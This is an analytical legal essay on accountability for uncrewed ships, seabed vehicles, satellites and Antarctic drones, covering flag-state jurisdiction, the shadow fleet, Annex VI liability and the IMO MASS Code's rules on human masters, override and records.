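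When a ship's flag state and owner both fail, a coastal state can be left with no obvious party to bill for a spill. This happened to Oman when the *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, ran aground inside a marine reserve off its coast while carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. Oil reached the mainland, and estimates of the cleanup cost run from $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer came forward.

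Many shadow tankers have since moved to the Russian flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) counts 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers that delivered Russian oil in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier. They carried 36 per cent of the oil the shadow fleet delivered that month. Over roughly the same period, shadow vessels under false flags fell from 120 to 48. These figures concern the trade in Russian oil, so they are compatible with IMO's much larger count. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, shows Russia's register growing too, from 280 vessels at the start of 2025 to 382 by June 2026.

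Detentions probably explain much of the change. The British defence think tank RUSI's commentary *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests that Russia turned to its own registry after cooperative registries refused the tankers and false flags became riskier. Russia had previously benefited from keeping its distance from the ships.

This makes it easier to identify an answerable state, because a tanker with a valid Russian registration has one. But Russia also gains exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, and a complaint about poor supervision would go to a government that wants the oil delivered.

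These ships still have crews, so officials who board one can question the captain as well as check the papers, and find out who has been giving the orders. If an uncrewed tanker had false papers and its owning company had been dissolved, officials would have only the equipment and its records to examine.

### When the control room is in another country

Even an honest registration may leave the flag state with little practical control over an uncrewed ship. Suppose the container ship is registered in Panama, while the people supervising it work in a remote operations centre in South Korea. Panama must exercise effective control over the ship, but its inspectors cannot enter the centre without permission.

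Halog and Margat think Panama's position is even weaker. They argue that Article 94 does not extend to the centre, because Article 86 limits Part VII of the Convention to areas of sea. An office cannot be a ship because it does not move, and they think its staff are not a crew because the word has a maritime meaning in the Convention.

Most writers on the subject disagree, and they seem to be right. Flag states have always done much of their work under Article 94 on land, such as keeping registers and setting training standards. Barnes treats the article as having no spatial limit, although it appears in the part on the high seas. Article 94 also lists a ship's master and crew separately from the ship, which makes it easier to apply the article to people who do the same jobs ashore.

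The *Saiga* judgment offers some further support. The Tribunal treated the ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as one unit linked to the flag state, so Saint Vincent could claim compensation for crew who were not its nationals. A person steering the ship from Busan is plainly involved in its operations. Halog and Margat object that the Tribunal was thinking of people and cargo physically connected with the ship, and in 1999 could not have had remote operators in mind. That is true, but it does not follow that a master who works ashore should fall outside Panama's law.

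The more serious problem is enforcement. Panama can pass a law requiring operators in Korea to keep certain records, but under *Lotus* it cannot send officials to seize them unless Korea agrees.

If intruders broke into the centre and took control of the ship, the Korean police could enter the building at once. Panama would have to ask Korea to act, and a delay of minutes could matter. Yet Korea has no duty under Article 94 to supervise the ship, because the ship does not fly the Korean flag. Korea would presumably act against intruders anyway, but it might have less interest in whether the centre's staff were adequately trained.

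Governments disagree about how serious the problem is when a ship's remote operations centre is outside its flag state. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, surveyed 12 states with a large share of world shipping tonnage. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle, while others mentioned conflicting laws and difficulties with enforcement. In IMO's Legal Committee, several delegations doubted that flag states would have enough access to centres abroad.

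The two states could solve this by agreeing that Korea will let Panamanian inspectors visit the centre, or will inspect it on Panama's behalf and share the results. The Legal Committee has generally supported using IMO's existing system for shipping companies as a model. Under that system, another government or an authorised organisation can certify a company wherever it is based. Halog and Margat point out that the comparison is imperfect. When a conventional shipping company has its office abroad, its navigators are still on a ship under the flag state's jurisdiction, whereas a certificate for a remote operations centre has to cover the navigators themselves.

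Korea might also withdraw its cooperation. This would probably breach the agreement, but Panama could not force its way into the building. Panama could withdraw the ship's safety certificate and ask port authorities to detain the ship, which would help if the ship was in port or heading for one.

Panama's role might become a formality if it delegated nearly everything to Korea. One state in the survey warned that such arrangements would reduce a flag state's duties to "notional rather than actual control". Halog and Margat conclude that current law bars states from registering autonomous ships whose remote operations centres are abroad, because effective control would be impossible.

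That goes too far, because Panama does not have to register the ship. It can refuse unless it gets access to the centre, a live copy of the operating data and a deposit that it can keep if the company breaks its promises. It can also insist on a backup centre in Panama. Whether these conditions amount to effective control will depend on how the arrangement works. The argument is much stronger against a state that registers the ship before asking where its operators are.

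### Should a genuine link mean the ability to audit software?

In July 2026 Bouyayachen proposed, in *Is the Captain a Code?*, that the genuine link between a ship and its flag state should depend on the state's capacity to supervise and audit the ship's navigation software and the systems around it. The Convention assumes that a flag state controls a ship through its master, but a qualified master on paper may control very little if software on remote servers makes the navigational decisions. On this view, a state that could not monitor a ship's automated decisions would, at least at first sight, be failing to exercise effective jurisdiction.

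Bouyayachen is thinking particularly of the shadow fleet, some of whose tankers broadcast false positions to hide transfers of oil between ships. Fully autonomous shadow fleets remain rare, but an owner could already blame an automated system for a false position, and the flag state could say it knew nothing about it. Under the proposal, the state's ignorance would count against it if it had never tried to find out.

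The attraction is that a flag state would have to examine whatever is steering the ship. Under Article 91, it could make this examination a condition of registration. It might require the owner to hand over test results, log the software's decisions and report every update. Updates matter because the system running in June may differ from the one surveyed in January.

Bouyayachen argues that Article 94 requires effective jurisdiction wherever the servers are, even though flag states with weak registries might reply that they cannot audit servers in other countries. Bouyayachen compares this with *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case about paper mills on a river between Uruguay and Argentina, in which the International Court of Justice discussed a state's duty to prevent harm across its borders.

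This shows at most that the duty exists, not how the state should perform it. The mills were in Uruguay, which could send inspectors to them whenever it liked. A flag state whose ship depends on servers in Singapore has no such power over those servers. It can make the shipowner promise access, but the shipowner may not control the servers either.

Lack of expertise is a separate problem that is easier to deal with. Small flag states already rely on classification societies to inspect hulls and engines that their own officials could not assess, and they could hire specialists to audit software too. International tribunals have also been reluctant to hold poorer states to a lower standard. In a 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber warned that a lower standard could encourage "sponsoring States of convenience". A state that can neither audit an autonomous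 ship nor pay for an audit can decline to register it.

The shadow fleet presents a harder objection to a test of technical capacity. Russia would easily pass because it has plenty of people who could audit navigation software, but it might not use that capacity against ships that carry its own oil. At the other extreme, a fraudulent registry could issue a false audit certificate as easily as a false registration.

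The proposal also would not change the effect of a missing link. After *Saiga*, other states still could not refuse to recognise the flag of a ship whose software nobody had checked. Bouyayachen's idea would probably be more useful as a reading of what Article 94 requires for autonomous ships. A state that registered such a ship without any means of checking its software would then struggle to argue that it had taken proper care.

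### What the flag state owes

A flag state must exercise due diligence over private ships, and the Tribunal has explained what this involves in two advisory opinions. These do not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case, but lawyers give them considerable weight.

The 2011 opinion concerned companies that mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, each of which needs a state to sponsor it. Under Article 139 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the sponsoring state must ensure that the company follows the rules, but it is not liable for the company's violations if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. The Seabed Disputes Chamber described the state's duty as one "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

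The same standard would apply to an uncrewed vehicle collecting minerals on the ocean floor. If the vehicle strayed into a protected area, the sponsoring state would have to show that it had suitable laws, inspected the company and enforced the conditions of the contract.

In 2015 the full Tribunal applied similar reasoning to flag states. A group of West African countries had asked what flag states owe when their vessels fish illegally in other countries' waters. The Tribunal said that a flag state must take the measures necessary to prevent this, and is liable only if it fails to take them. The state's laws must include "enforcement mechanisms to monitor and secure compliance".

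Just before that opinion, Barnes suggested that a single violation by a state's ships would probably not show a lack of due diligence, but that a pattern of violations might. The Tribunal instead held that the number of illegal fishing incidents was not relevant to whether the flag state had breached its duty. A claimant may still use a long list of incidents to decide where to look, but has to show what the state failed to do.

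The opinion was about fishing, but applying it to autonomous navigation is a fairly small step, because the Tribunal based its reasoning partly on the general duty in Article 94. Barnes notes that due diligence requires greater care for riskier activities. A large uncrewed tanker in a busy strait should therefore receive much closer attention than a small survey boat in empty ocean. Barnes also notes that a state's limited technical knowledge does not excuse it altogether.

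In the Panamanian example, Panama could owe nothing if it had carefully checked the remote operations centre, even if an operator in Busan had fallen asleep.

### The same accident at sea and in orbit

The outcome would be different if the operator had been looking after a satellite. On the usual reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the operator's state would be responsible for a breach even if it had supervised the operator carefully. Launching states must also pay for certain damage under the Liability Convention.

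The table shows what a state itself would have to pay for in a hypothetical case. The state registers an uncrewed ship, sponsors an uncrewed mining vehicle on the deep seabed, and licenses, launches and registers a satellite. Private companies run all three machines, and each machine damages foreign property.

| What happened | Ship: flag state | Mining vehicle: sponsoring state | Satellite: launching state |
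|---|---|---|---|
| The state supervised properly, but the company was careless | Nothing | Nothing | Damage on the ground, and damage in orbit caused by the company's fault |
| The state supervised properly, and nobody was careless | Nothing | Nothing | Damage on the ground only |
| The state failed to supervise, and this caused the damage | The damage caused by its failure | The damage caused by its failure | Damage on the ground, and damage in orbit if fault is proved |

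The shipowner or the mining company may still have to pay when its state does not. But if the company has disappeared, as the owner of the *Caroline Bezengi* had, the difference between the columns may determine whether the victim gets anything.

Liability also affects how carefully a state chooses what to register. In 2024 the Cook Islands had one of the world's fastest-growing ship registries. About 50 ageing tankers from the Russian trade joined it that year, but the register was expected to earn only about NZ$66,000 a year. A cleanup on the scale of the one in Oman would cost more than the register could earn in several thousand years. If flag states were liable as launching states are, no finance ministry would accept those ships without solid insurance. Some of the owners turned away would probably buy false papers, leaving no flag state to pay for a cleanup.

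## Permits, inspection and liability for machines in Antarctica

An uncrewed ship keeps its flag state when it sails into Antarctic waters. A drone launched from the ice may not be tied to a single state in this way, so governments mostly regulate the expedition that brings it. One government approves the expedition before it leaves, and others may inspect it after it arrives.

Suppose Japanese researchers at Syowa Station want to count penguins with a drone and send an autonomous underwater vehicle beneath a nearby ice shelf. Syowa is a Japanese station in a sector that Norway claims. Japan does not recognise the claim, Norway has not dropped it, and the researchers do not need Norwegian permission.

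### How the treaty avoids the sovereignty dispute

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets the territorial claims aside. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new one. Norway can therefore let the drone fly without weakening its claim, though without this rule its silence might have looked like consent.

Article VII allows the consultative parties, the states that take decisions at the treaty's meetings, to appoint observers. These observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect any station, installation or piece of equipment. They may also inspect ships and aircraft where they load or unload.

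Article VIII covers jurisdiction only over observers, scientists on exchange between expeditions, and the staff accompanying either group. Only their own state has jurisdiction over what they do in Antarctica as part of their work. If a Japanese scientist on exchange at an Australian station crashed a drone into a fuel tank, only Japan could prosecute.

For everyone else, including tourists, pilots, mechanics and most scientists at their own country's stations, the article leaves each government's position on jurisdiction unchanged, according to the text in the National Archives of Australia's *Antarctic Treaty*. A claimant state can maintain that its law applies to all of them within its sector, while other states insist that jurisdiction depends on nationality. If two governments disagree over who has jurisdiction over a person, the treaty only requires them to consult each other immediately.

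Article VIII also covers only what people do while they are in Antarctica. An engineer who supervises the underwater vehicle by satellite is under the jurisdiction of the country they work from, whether that is Japan or Chile.

The treaty connects the machine itself to a state through the expedition. Article VII(5) (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) requires each party to give the others advance notice of all expeditions by its ships or nationals, and all expeditions organised in or setting out from its territory. If the Japanese team sails from Australia, both countries must give notice. The overlap is useful because at least one state will almost always have a duty to announce an expedition. However, *Beyond Article V* (McGee and Shibata, 2026) notes that states have differed over which activities they must announce.

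### What the Japanese team must do first

Advance notice matters all the more because the main environmental rules depend on it. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, in force since 1998, made Antarctica a nature reserve and banned mining there. It also requires an environmental assessment of every activity that needs advance notice. McGee and Shibata set out the three levels:

| Likely impact | What the operator must prepare |
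|---|---|
| Less than minor or transitory | No further assessment |
| Minor or transitory | An Initial Environmental Evaluation, which considers alternatives |
| More than minor or transitory | A Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation, which also considers not going ahead at all |

A few flights by a small drone might need only the lowest level of assessment. The underwater vehicle is harder to classify, because the level depends largely on what it would leave behind if it failed to return. The operator's government decides which level applies. Other parties can comment on a draft comprehensive evaluation, but they cannot veto the project.

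This works badly if a government does not ask for an assessment. In 2020 Russia planned to send the *Sevmorput*, a nuclear-powered ship, to Antarctica with building materials for its Vostok station. McGee and Shibata found no public record of a specific assessment for the voyage. Mechanical trouble ended the trip early, and nobody raised the missing assessment at the treaty meetings in 2021. A small submersible could surely escape comment too.

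The next step is a national permit. In Japan, the organiser of an Antarctic activity, such as a travel agency or the coordinator of a research project, must apply to the Minister of the Environment for confirmation of the plan. Until recently, this system did not cover research ships that did not land in Antarctica, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act Partially Amending the Act on Environmental Protection*. A team that released an underwater vehicle from such a ship and recovered it at sea would presumably have needed no confirmation. An amendment that the Japanese government drew up in 2026 extends the system to these ships and to tourist ships that do not land. It also requires applicants to describe their preventive measures, prepare a contingency plan and show that they can pay for an emergency.

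The drone also has its own rules. In 2018 the treaty parties adopted environmental guidelines for remotely piloted aircraft, and the Council of Managers of National Antarctic Programs, which represents the government bodies that run expeditions, publishes a handbook for operators. *Regulating unmanned aircraft systems in Antarctica* (2024) describes these rules as fragmented soft law and recommends a binding measure, or at least a resolution. A national authority can make the guidelines binding on its own researchers by writing them into a permit. But the guidelines cover only aircraft, so the underwater vehicle is governed by its general assessment and any conditions Japan attaches.

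The case for allowing scientific drones is strong. The Australian Antarctic Program uses them to find crevasses and inspect roofs, jobs that are dangerous for people. When part of a glacier near China's Zhongshan Station collapsed in 2017, a drone surveyed the new pit. Drones can also count animals with less disturbance than a team on foot. But cold and strong winds can make them crash, they can injure wildlife, and any vegetation they damage may take years to recover.

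### Different rules for scientists and tourists

National programmes received a handbook on flying drones, while the International Association of Antarctica Tour Operators, a trade body, temporarily banned its members' passengers from using them. Leary (2017), in *Drones on ice*, considered the handbook and the ban a good first response but not sufficient. By 2024, according to *Regulating unmanned aircraft systems in Antarctica*, travel companies and tourists could use drones with proper permission.

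A scientist's drone disturbs a penguin as much as a tourist's does. Treating them differently makes sense mainly because a research flight may replace a more intrusive visit, and because a research programme can train its pilots and ground them if they misbehave. A cruise ship, by contrast, may carry hundreds of passengers who all want the same photograph. The tour operators' association can discipline its members, but a private yacht whose operator never joined is bound only by its government's permit.

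### What an inspector can find out

In January 2026 the United States inspected sites that included stations of Australia, China, India and Russia, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. There is no comparable right to inspect on the high seas, where a warship usually needs special grounds to board a foreign ship. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty consented to inspection in advance, and each consultative party received the same right in return. Consenting posed little risk to their territorial positions, because under Article IV an inspection cannot affect a claim.

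Observers can look and report, but they cannot arrest anyone or switch anything off. If an American observer found that the drone at Syowa had flown over a colony its permit put off limits, the United States could publish the finding and complain to Japan. It would then be up to Japan to punish the operator.

Inspection also reveals less about an autonomous machine than about a fuel store. An observer can check whether the drone in the hangar matches the one Japan announced. It is unclear whether the right to inspect "equipment" includes its software and flight records, since the drafters had no reason to consider the question in 1959. Observers cannot inspect the underwater vehicle until it surfaces, and a control room in Tokyo is outside the treaty area. Japan could partly solve these problems by requiring the team to keep readable records at the station.

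### Who pays after an environmental emergency

The parties adopted Annex VI to the Madrid Protocol in 2005. It covers accidents that cause or imminently threaten significant harm to the Antarctic environment. The Dutch treaty gazette published the annex's English text in *Protocol betreffende milieubescherming bij het Verdrag inzake Antarctica* (2005). The annex is not yet in force, but it sets out fairly completely who must deal with a dangerous machine.

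A lost drone would probably not count as an emergency, but an autonomous tractor that drove into a station's fuel tanks and sent diesel towards the sea might well. The annex would place the duty to respond on the operator, the person or organisation that organised the activity. Individual employees and contractors are not operators, nor is a company that only supplied the tractor's software. This avoids most of the argument about developers that complicates responsibility for satellites. Under the annex, the operator also belongs to the state where it organised the activity, which is the state that had to authorise it.

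What the operator then owes depends on who deals with the spill.

| Who takes prompt and effective action | What the operator owes under Annex VI |
|---|---|
| The operator | Nothing, however serious the damage |
| The operator's state or another party | The cost of that action, up to a limit |
| Nobody | Roughly what the action would have cost, up to the same limit |

Money paid in the last case is meant to go to an international fund, which can reimburse states for their response costs, including when nobody can identify the operator.

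Liability is strict, so the operator has to pay even if nobody was careless. The operator is exempt only if it proves that the emergency resulted from an act necessary to protect human life, an exceptional and unforeseeable natural disaster, terrorism or an act of belligerency. Software faults are not among these exemptions, so an operator whose tractor misread the terrain could not avoid paying by proving that it had tested the software thoroughly.

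But the annex makes operators pay only for failing to respond, not for the harm itself. *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability* (Ferrada and Caldera, 2024) points out that an operator that cleans up promptly has no duty to restore what it has destroyed. It gives the example of the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine ship that sank in 1989 and caused severe environmental damage. Even if the annex had been in force, it would probably have imposed no liability, because an emergency response followed.

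The limits are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. For an accident that does not involve a ship, such as the tractor accident, the limit is 3 million SDR. For a ship of up to 2,000 tons it is 1 million, and it rises with tonnage, reaching 12.2 million for a 30,000-ton cruise ship. The annex counts submersibles as ships, so an underwater glider is a ship for this purpose, and a small underwater vehicle has a third of the tractor's limit. The limits do not apply if the operator caused the emergency intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

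Each party must require its operators to carry insurance or another financial guarantee that covers, up to these limits, the cost of other states' response. A state may self-insure its own programme. Ferrada and Caldera think it is unclear how well this insurance will work.

A state is not liable for a private operator's failure to respond if the state took appropriate measures to make operators comply. This resembles the flag state's duty of due diligence. A state is liable for its state operators, however, and each party decides which of its operators count as such, according to the notes to New Zealand's *Antarctica (Environmental Protection: Liability Annex) Amendment Bill*.

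The annex also encourages other parties to act when an operator does not. They must normally tell the operator's state first and give it a chance to respond, but they can act immediately if serious harm is imminent and waiting would be unreasonable. Australia could therefore contain the diesel without first establishing whose tractor had spilled it. The annex is less useful against a tractor that has only started to behave oddly, because other states can respond under it only once an accidental event causes or imminently threatens serious harm.

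Existing shipping treaties do not fill the gap until the annex enters into force. MLAANZ's *Pollution incident would prompt Antarctic legal quandary* (2021) reports that the conventions on fuel spills and wrecks rely on coastal states, and Antarctica has none that other countries generally recognise. They therefore arguably do not apply there, except perhaps for some preventive measures.

### Why the annex is still not in force

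All 28 states that were consultative parties in 2005 must approve Annex VI before it takes effect. Ferrada and Caldera counted 19 approvals in May 2024, and Japan's outline of its amending act gives the same number for January 2026. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2025) listed the nine states that had not approved it as Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Colombia, Czechia and Türkiye have also approved it, but they do not count towards the 28.

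Ferrada and Caldera give three reasons for the delay. Several governments disliked the final text, some because it did not require anyone to restore the environment. Governments may also have to pay a great deal, since most operators other than tour companies are national programmes. Finally, Antarctica is a low priority for many governments. Ferrada and Caldera quote a former head of the treaty's secretariat, who observed that once delegates go home, "the Antarctic appears to go to the bottom of the attention pile".

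Cost probably had more influence on the annex's content than on which states have approved it. In 1988 the parties adopted a convention on Antarctic mining that would have made operators strictly liable for environmental damage itself, but it never entered into force. Private companies would mostly have paid. Ferrada and Caldera suggest that states became less willing to impose liability once they were likely to be the ones paying. But Britain, Russia and Australia have approved the annex despite their large programmes, while Belgium and Bulgaria, with small programmes, have not. Lack of attention seems to explain those two better than cost does.

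Some governments have already passed laws to implement the annex. Sweden's has been in force since 2006, and India passed its own before approving the annex. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Germany have suspended theirs until the annex takes effect.

### Whether the model would survive more traffic

Permits and open inspection have allowed states to regulate Antarctica without agreeing who owns it. But the conditions are unusually favourable. Expeditions are few and expensive, most need government support or a commercial ship, and they leave from a small number of ports and airfields where officials can ask for their papers. A cheap machine that could travel there by itself would weaken this control.

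Tourist ship traffic is already growing, from 234 voyages in the 2011–12 season to 562 in 2024–25, according to tour operators' association figures in the Japanese outline. More operators also means more opportunity to look for a lenient government. The Comité Maritime International's *Working Paper on Liability for Environmental Emergencies in Antarctic Waters* (2023) warns that states could impose inconsistent standards on their operators under Annex VI. A tour company might then organise its voyages from whichever country scrutinises its drones least, much as shipowners choose flags.

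Commercial activity has also put less pressure on the system than it might have, because the Madrid Protocol bans mining. Fishing continues, but Ferrada and Caldera note that it is outside the Protocol's environmental rules, and the parties left it out of Annex VI despite objections from some delegations. Many of the rules that apply to a drone counting penguins would therefore not apply to an autonomous fishing vessel.

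The rules are hard to adapt because changes require consensus. At the consultative meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to make emperor penguins a specially protected species. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that China and Russia opposed the proposal and it failed. The host country's communiqué mentions no decision on drones or other uncrewed systems. It records further work on a framework for tourism and a resolution urging governments to make better use of the system for exchanging information about their activities.

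One benefit of consensus is that a government is more likely to enforce a rule on its own expeditions if it has agreed to it, and nobody else can easily do so. The parties next meet in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027, but Japan can already require a recovery plan, a tracking beacon and a record of the software's decisions before it lets the underwater vehicle go.

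## Keeping a human in command of a distant machine

Making someone responsible for a distant machine achieves little if that person cannot tell what it is doing or cannot stop it. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026, is the most detailed international attempt to deal with this problem. It covers ships on which autonomous or remotely operated technology adds to or replaces the onboard crew's work, but not ships that merely have better automation. The code is voluntary, so nearly every provision uses the word "should".

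### The master and the handover of command

Every ship under the code should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation, and the master should have the means to intervene. The master may work ashore only if no one is on board. Operators ashore could therefore steer a ship with three engineers on board, but its master would have to be aboard too.

If an uncrewed ship picked up survivors from a lifeboat, it would have people on board, so under a literal reading of this rule its master would be in the wrong place. The drafters can't have meant this, because the search and rescue chapter provides for survivors to talk to the remote operations centre.

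Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. On a long crossing, command might pass from one person ashore to another at the end of every shift. Before taking over, the incoming master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation and become familiar with both the ship and the centre. Two places should never be able to control the ship at once, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which place has control. Otherwise two centres might send conflicting orders, or each might assume that the other was keeping watch.

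The chapter on manning does not prevent one person from being master of several ships at once. A centre that runs several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and an overall plan for keeping watch that every flag state involved has approved. Adding a second ship may mean reviewing the original approval. In an emergency, the master and other dedicated operators should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. One master could hardly do that for two ships if both were on fire, so the centre would need someone else qualified to take command of one of them.

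### Dividing the work between people and software

Before a ship can get its certificate, its owner must describe in writing which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs each one, who or what supervises it, and from where. A further summary shows how tasks are divided between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should be detailed enough for the flag state's maritime authority to judge whether the operators could cope with the workload.

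Software may supervise other software, since the code defines an "agent" that performs or supervises an action as either a human or a computer system. Friedman (2026), working from a draft of the code, wondered in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* whether an entire remote operations centre could run without people. In the adopted text a remote operator is "a qualified person", so software may help to run the centre but cannot replace all its staff.

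Requiring human oversight of an autonomous ship is less of a contradiction than Friedman thinks. Under the code, an autonomous process determines its own actions "under specified conditions", and a person can watch it and step in when those conditions change. A more troublesome provision is that the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. When another vessel turns unexpectedly, software may react faster than any human. If the provision meant that a person must be able to do equally well at that moment, the software could never take on the tasks at which it is most useful.

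Under the rules on voyage planning, navigation software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. Once the master has settled the route before departure, the software may follow it within set limits and steer around traffic without approval for each turn. It should alert the master if circumstances call for leaving the plan.

### Connection and override

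The delay, capacity and reliability of the connection between ship and shore should be good enough for safe operation, and the connection should keep working after any single failure. The ship should monitor the connection and, if necessary, enter a fallback state, a predefined condition meant to keep it safe until normal operation resumes. The code sets no maximum delay or length of outage. The owner proposes these limits for each ship, and the flag state's authority decides whether to accept them.

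According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, some governments at the May 2026 meeting thought the code did not deal sufficiently with connectivity. They proposed an analysis of network capacity and an oversight system like the one for maritime distress communications. This seems sensible, because a flag state that examines ships one at a time could miss that a hundred of them depend on the same satellite operator.

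The override for navigation should be simple to use, independent of the system it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. It needs to be independent because a stop button built into the navigation software might freeze when the software did. But an order from shore still has to travel over the communications link, so the container ship that lost contact in mid-Atlantic could have had a working override that nobody was able to reach.

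A flag state may waive the code's chapters on override and connectivity in full, depending on how the ship will operate. The requirement that the master have the means to intervene applies in all cases, so a flag state that waived the override would still have to explain how the master could intervene without it.

### Auditing the software and keeping records

Software should be auditable and traceable to whoever develops, deploys or operates it. All its decision-making should also be transparent and explainable, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, reads this less strictly. On this reading, an explanation would be enough if it let a person judge whether an output was reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, without reconstructing every computational step. That standard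 is more achievable, but it still depends on the person knowing when those conditions no longer hold.

The code provides for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's security or stability. A ship's safety certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. An owner who moved a ship from a strict registry to a lax one could therefore not keep the old certificate, although the lax registry could issue its own.

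The ship's systems should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation, including the software's decisions. The flag state and other marine accident investigators should get these records on request. Thirty days is probably enough for an accident that is noticed immediately, provided that somebody secures the data. But a ship travelling at 15 knots covers 10,800 nautical miles in that time, and on a longer voyage the record of an early software fault might be gone before the ship reached port. A flag state worried about slower discoveries can insist on a longer period.

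### Responsible but unable to act

Writers on autonomous machines often worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for what the machine did. Leite Neves da Luz thinks the danger at sea is more precisely a capability gap, in which someone is responsible for operating the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to do so. The code requires that there always be a master, but an owner could comply by appointing someone with little real influence over the ship.

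Imagine that the master of the container ship, at a desk in Busan, receives an alarm three minutes before the ship will reach a fishing boat. The screen shows the turn the software has planned but not whether it has detected a second boat. The master needs two minutes to work this out, while an alarm from another ship sounds and the container ship travels another 930 metres. The master then presses the override too late for the ship to turn away, even though a qualified person was formally in charge throughout.

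According to Leite Neves da Luz, real control requires information that people can understand, enough time to act on it, clear lines of authority among everyone involved, and records that let investigators reconstruct events later. Better software might have given this master the information sooner, but the second alarm was a staffing problem. The records also matter to the master, because they could show that intervention was never realistically possible.

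An uncrewed ship's limitations can also lead to a breach of the law of the sea. Under Article 98 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must require the masters of its ships to help people in danger. A master ashore can send an uncrewed ship to a life raft, but the survivors may be too exhausted to climb its side. The code therefore provides for rescue equipment that works without a crew and for a place to shelter the people it brings aboard.

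Having the master on board does not remove the problem entirely. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (June 2026) reported on a plan to study an ore carrier whose crew would leave the bridge empty in low-risk conditions such as open ocean. Many in the industry regard this as the most realistic form of autonomous shipping in the near term. A lost satellite link would matter much less on such a ship, but an officer woken by an alarm may reach the bridge knowing less about the surrounding traffic than an operator ashore who has been watching it for an hour.

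### What the code leaves open

The code covers cargo ships, generally those of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The code excludes passenger ships, warships, government ships on non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft. Even for an ordinary cargo ship, it applies only where the flag state considers existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

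It also contains no rules on liability. As Leite Neves da Luz points out, it does not determine who pays for an accident, whether anyone has committed a crime, or whether a state is responsible for what the software did. At the May meeting one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with more autonomy, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. The committee also saw no current need for separate provisions on how a master may delegate tasks. A master who wants to sleep while an operator watches the ship will have to rely on the approved division of tasks and the flag state's own law.

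Friedman also suggests that a spill caused entirely by software might fall outside some duties in the Convention on the Law of the Sea, because the Convention defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea. This seems unlikely, since the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people loaded the oil and sent the ship to sea. Friedman makes a stronger point about cybersecurity. The code deals mainly with attacks on the ship and contains little about what the ship's own systems might do to others, such as collecting sensitive information while passing a foreign coast.

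### The trial phase and the binding code

IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before then it wants to learn from the voluntary code through a trial called the experience-building phase. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed to hold this trial, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it.

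The committee passed that task to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the committee has not decided on the trial's framework. The draft instructions for the session are to write the framework, design a standard reporting form and specify a database for the results.

The timetable may well slip. In May, several delegations called it unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force instead of 2032. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider. A long delay would leave each flag state to decide whether to follow the code, including the registries least inclined to do so.

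The trial's value will depend on what shipowners report. Leite Neves da Luz argues that it should record more than the number of voyages completed without an accident. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more, as would tests of handovers between centres, weak connections, simultaneous alarms on several ships and overrides under time pressure. Owners have an obvious reason not to volunteer such results. A standard form, which Japan has proposed, would make the reports easier to compare, but governments may also have to promise that a company will not lose its certificate merely for reporting a failed override.

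### How far a machine travels before an order arrives

Whether a human can usefully override a machine depends partly on simple arithmetic. The machine keeps moving while its last image travels to the operator, while the operator decides what to do, and while the order travels back. The distance it covers is therefore

distance = speed × (image delay + decision time + order delay).

A ship at 15 knots moves 7.7 metres per second, and both rovers travel at 4.2 centimetres per second, or about 150 metres an hour. A signal to or from the ship takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive if it goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Signals take about 1.3 seconds between the Earth and the Moon, and 3 to 22 minutes between the Earth and Mars. The figures in the table include no time for the operator to decide.

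| Machine | Delay before a stop order can arrive | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ship with a working satellite link | About half a second | About 4 m |
| Ship that loses its link for ten minutes | 10 minutes | About 4.6 km |
| Rover on the Moon | 2.6 seconds | About 11 cm |
| Rover on Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | About 15 m |
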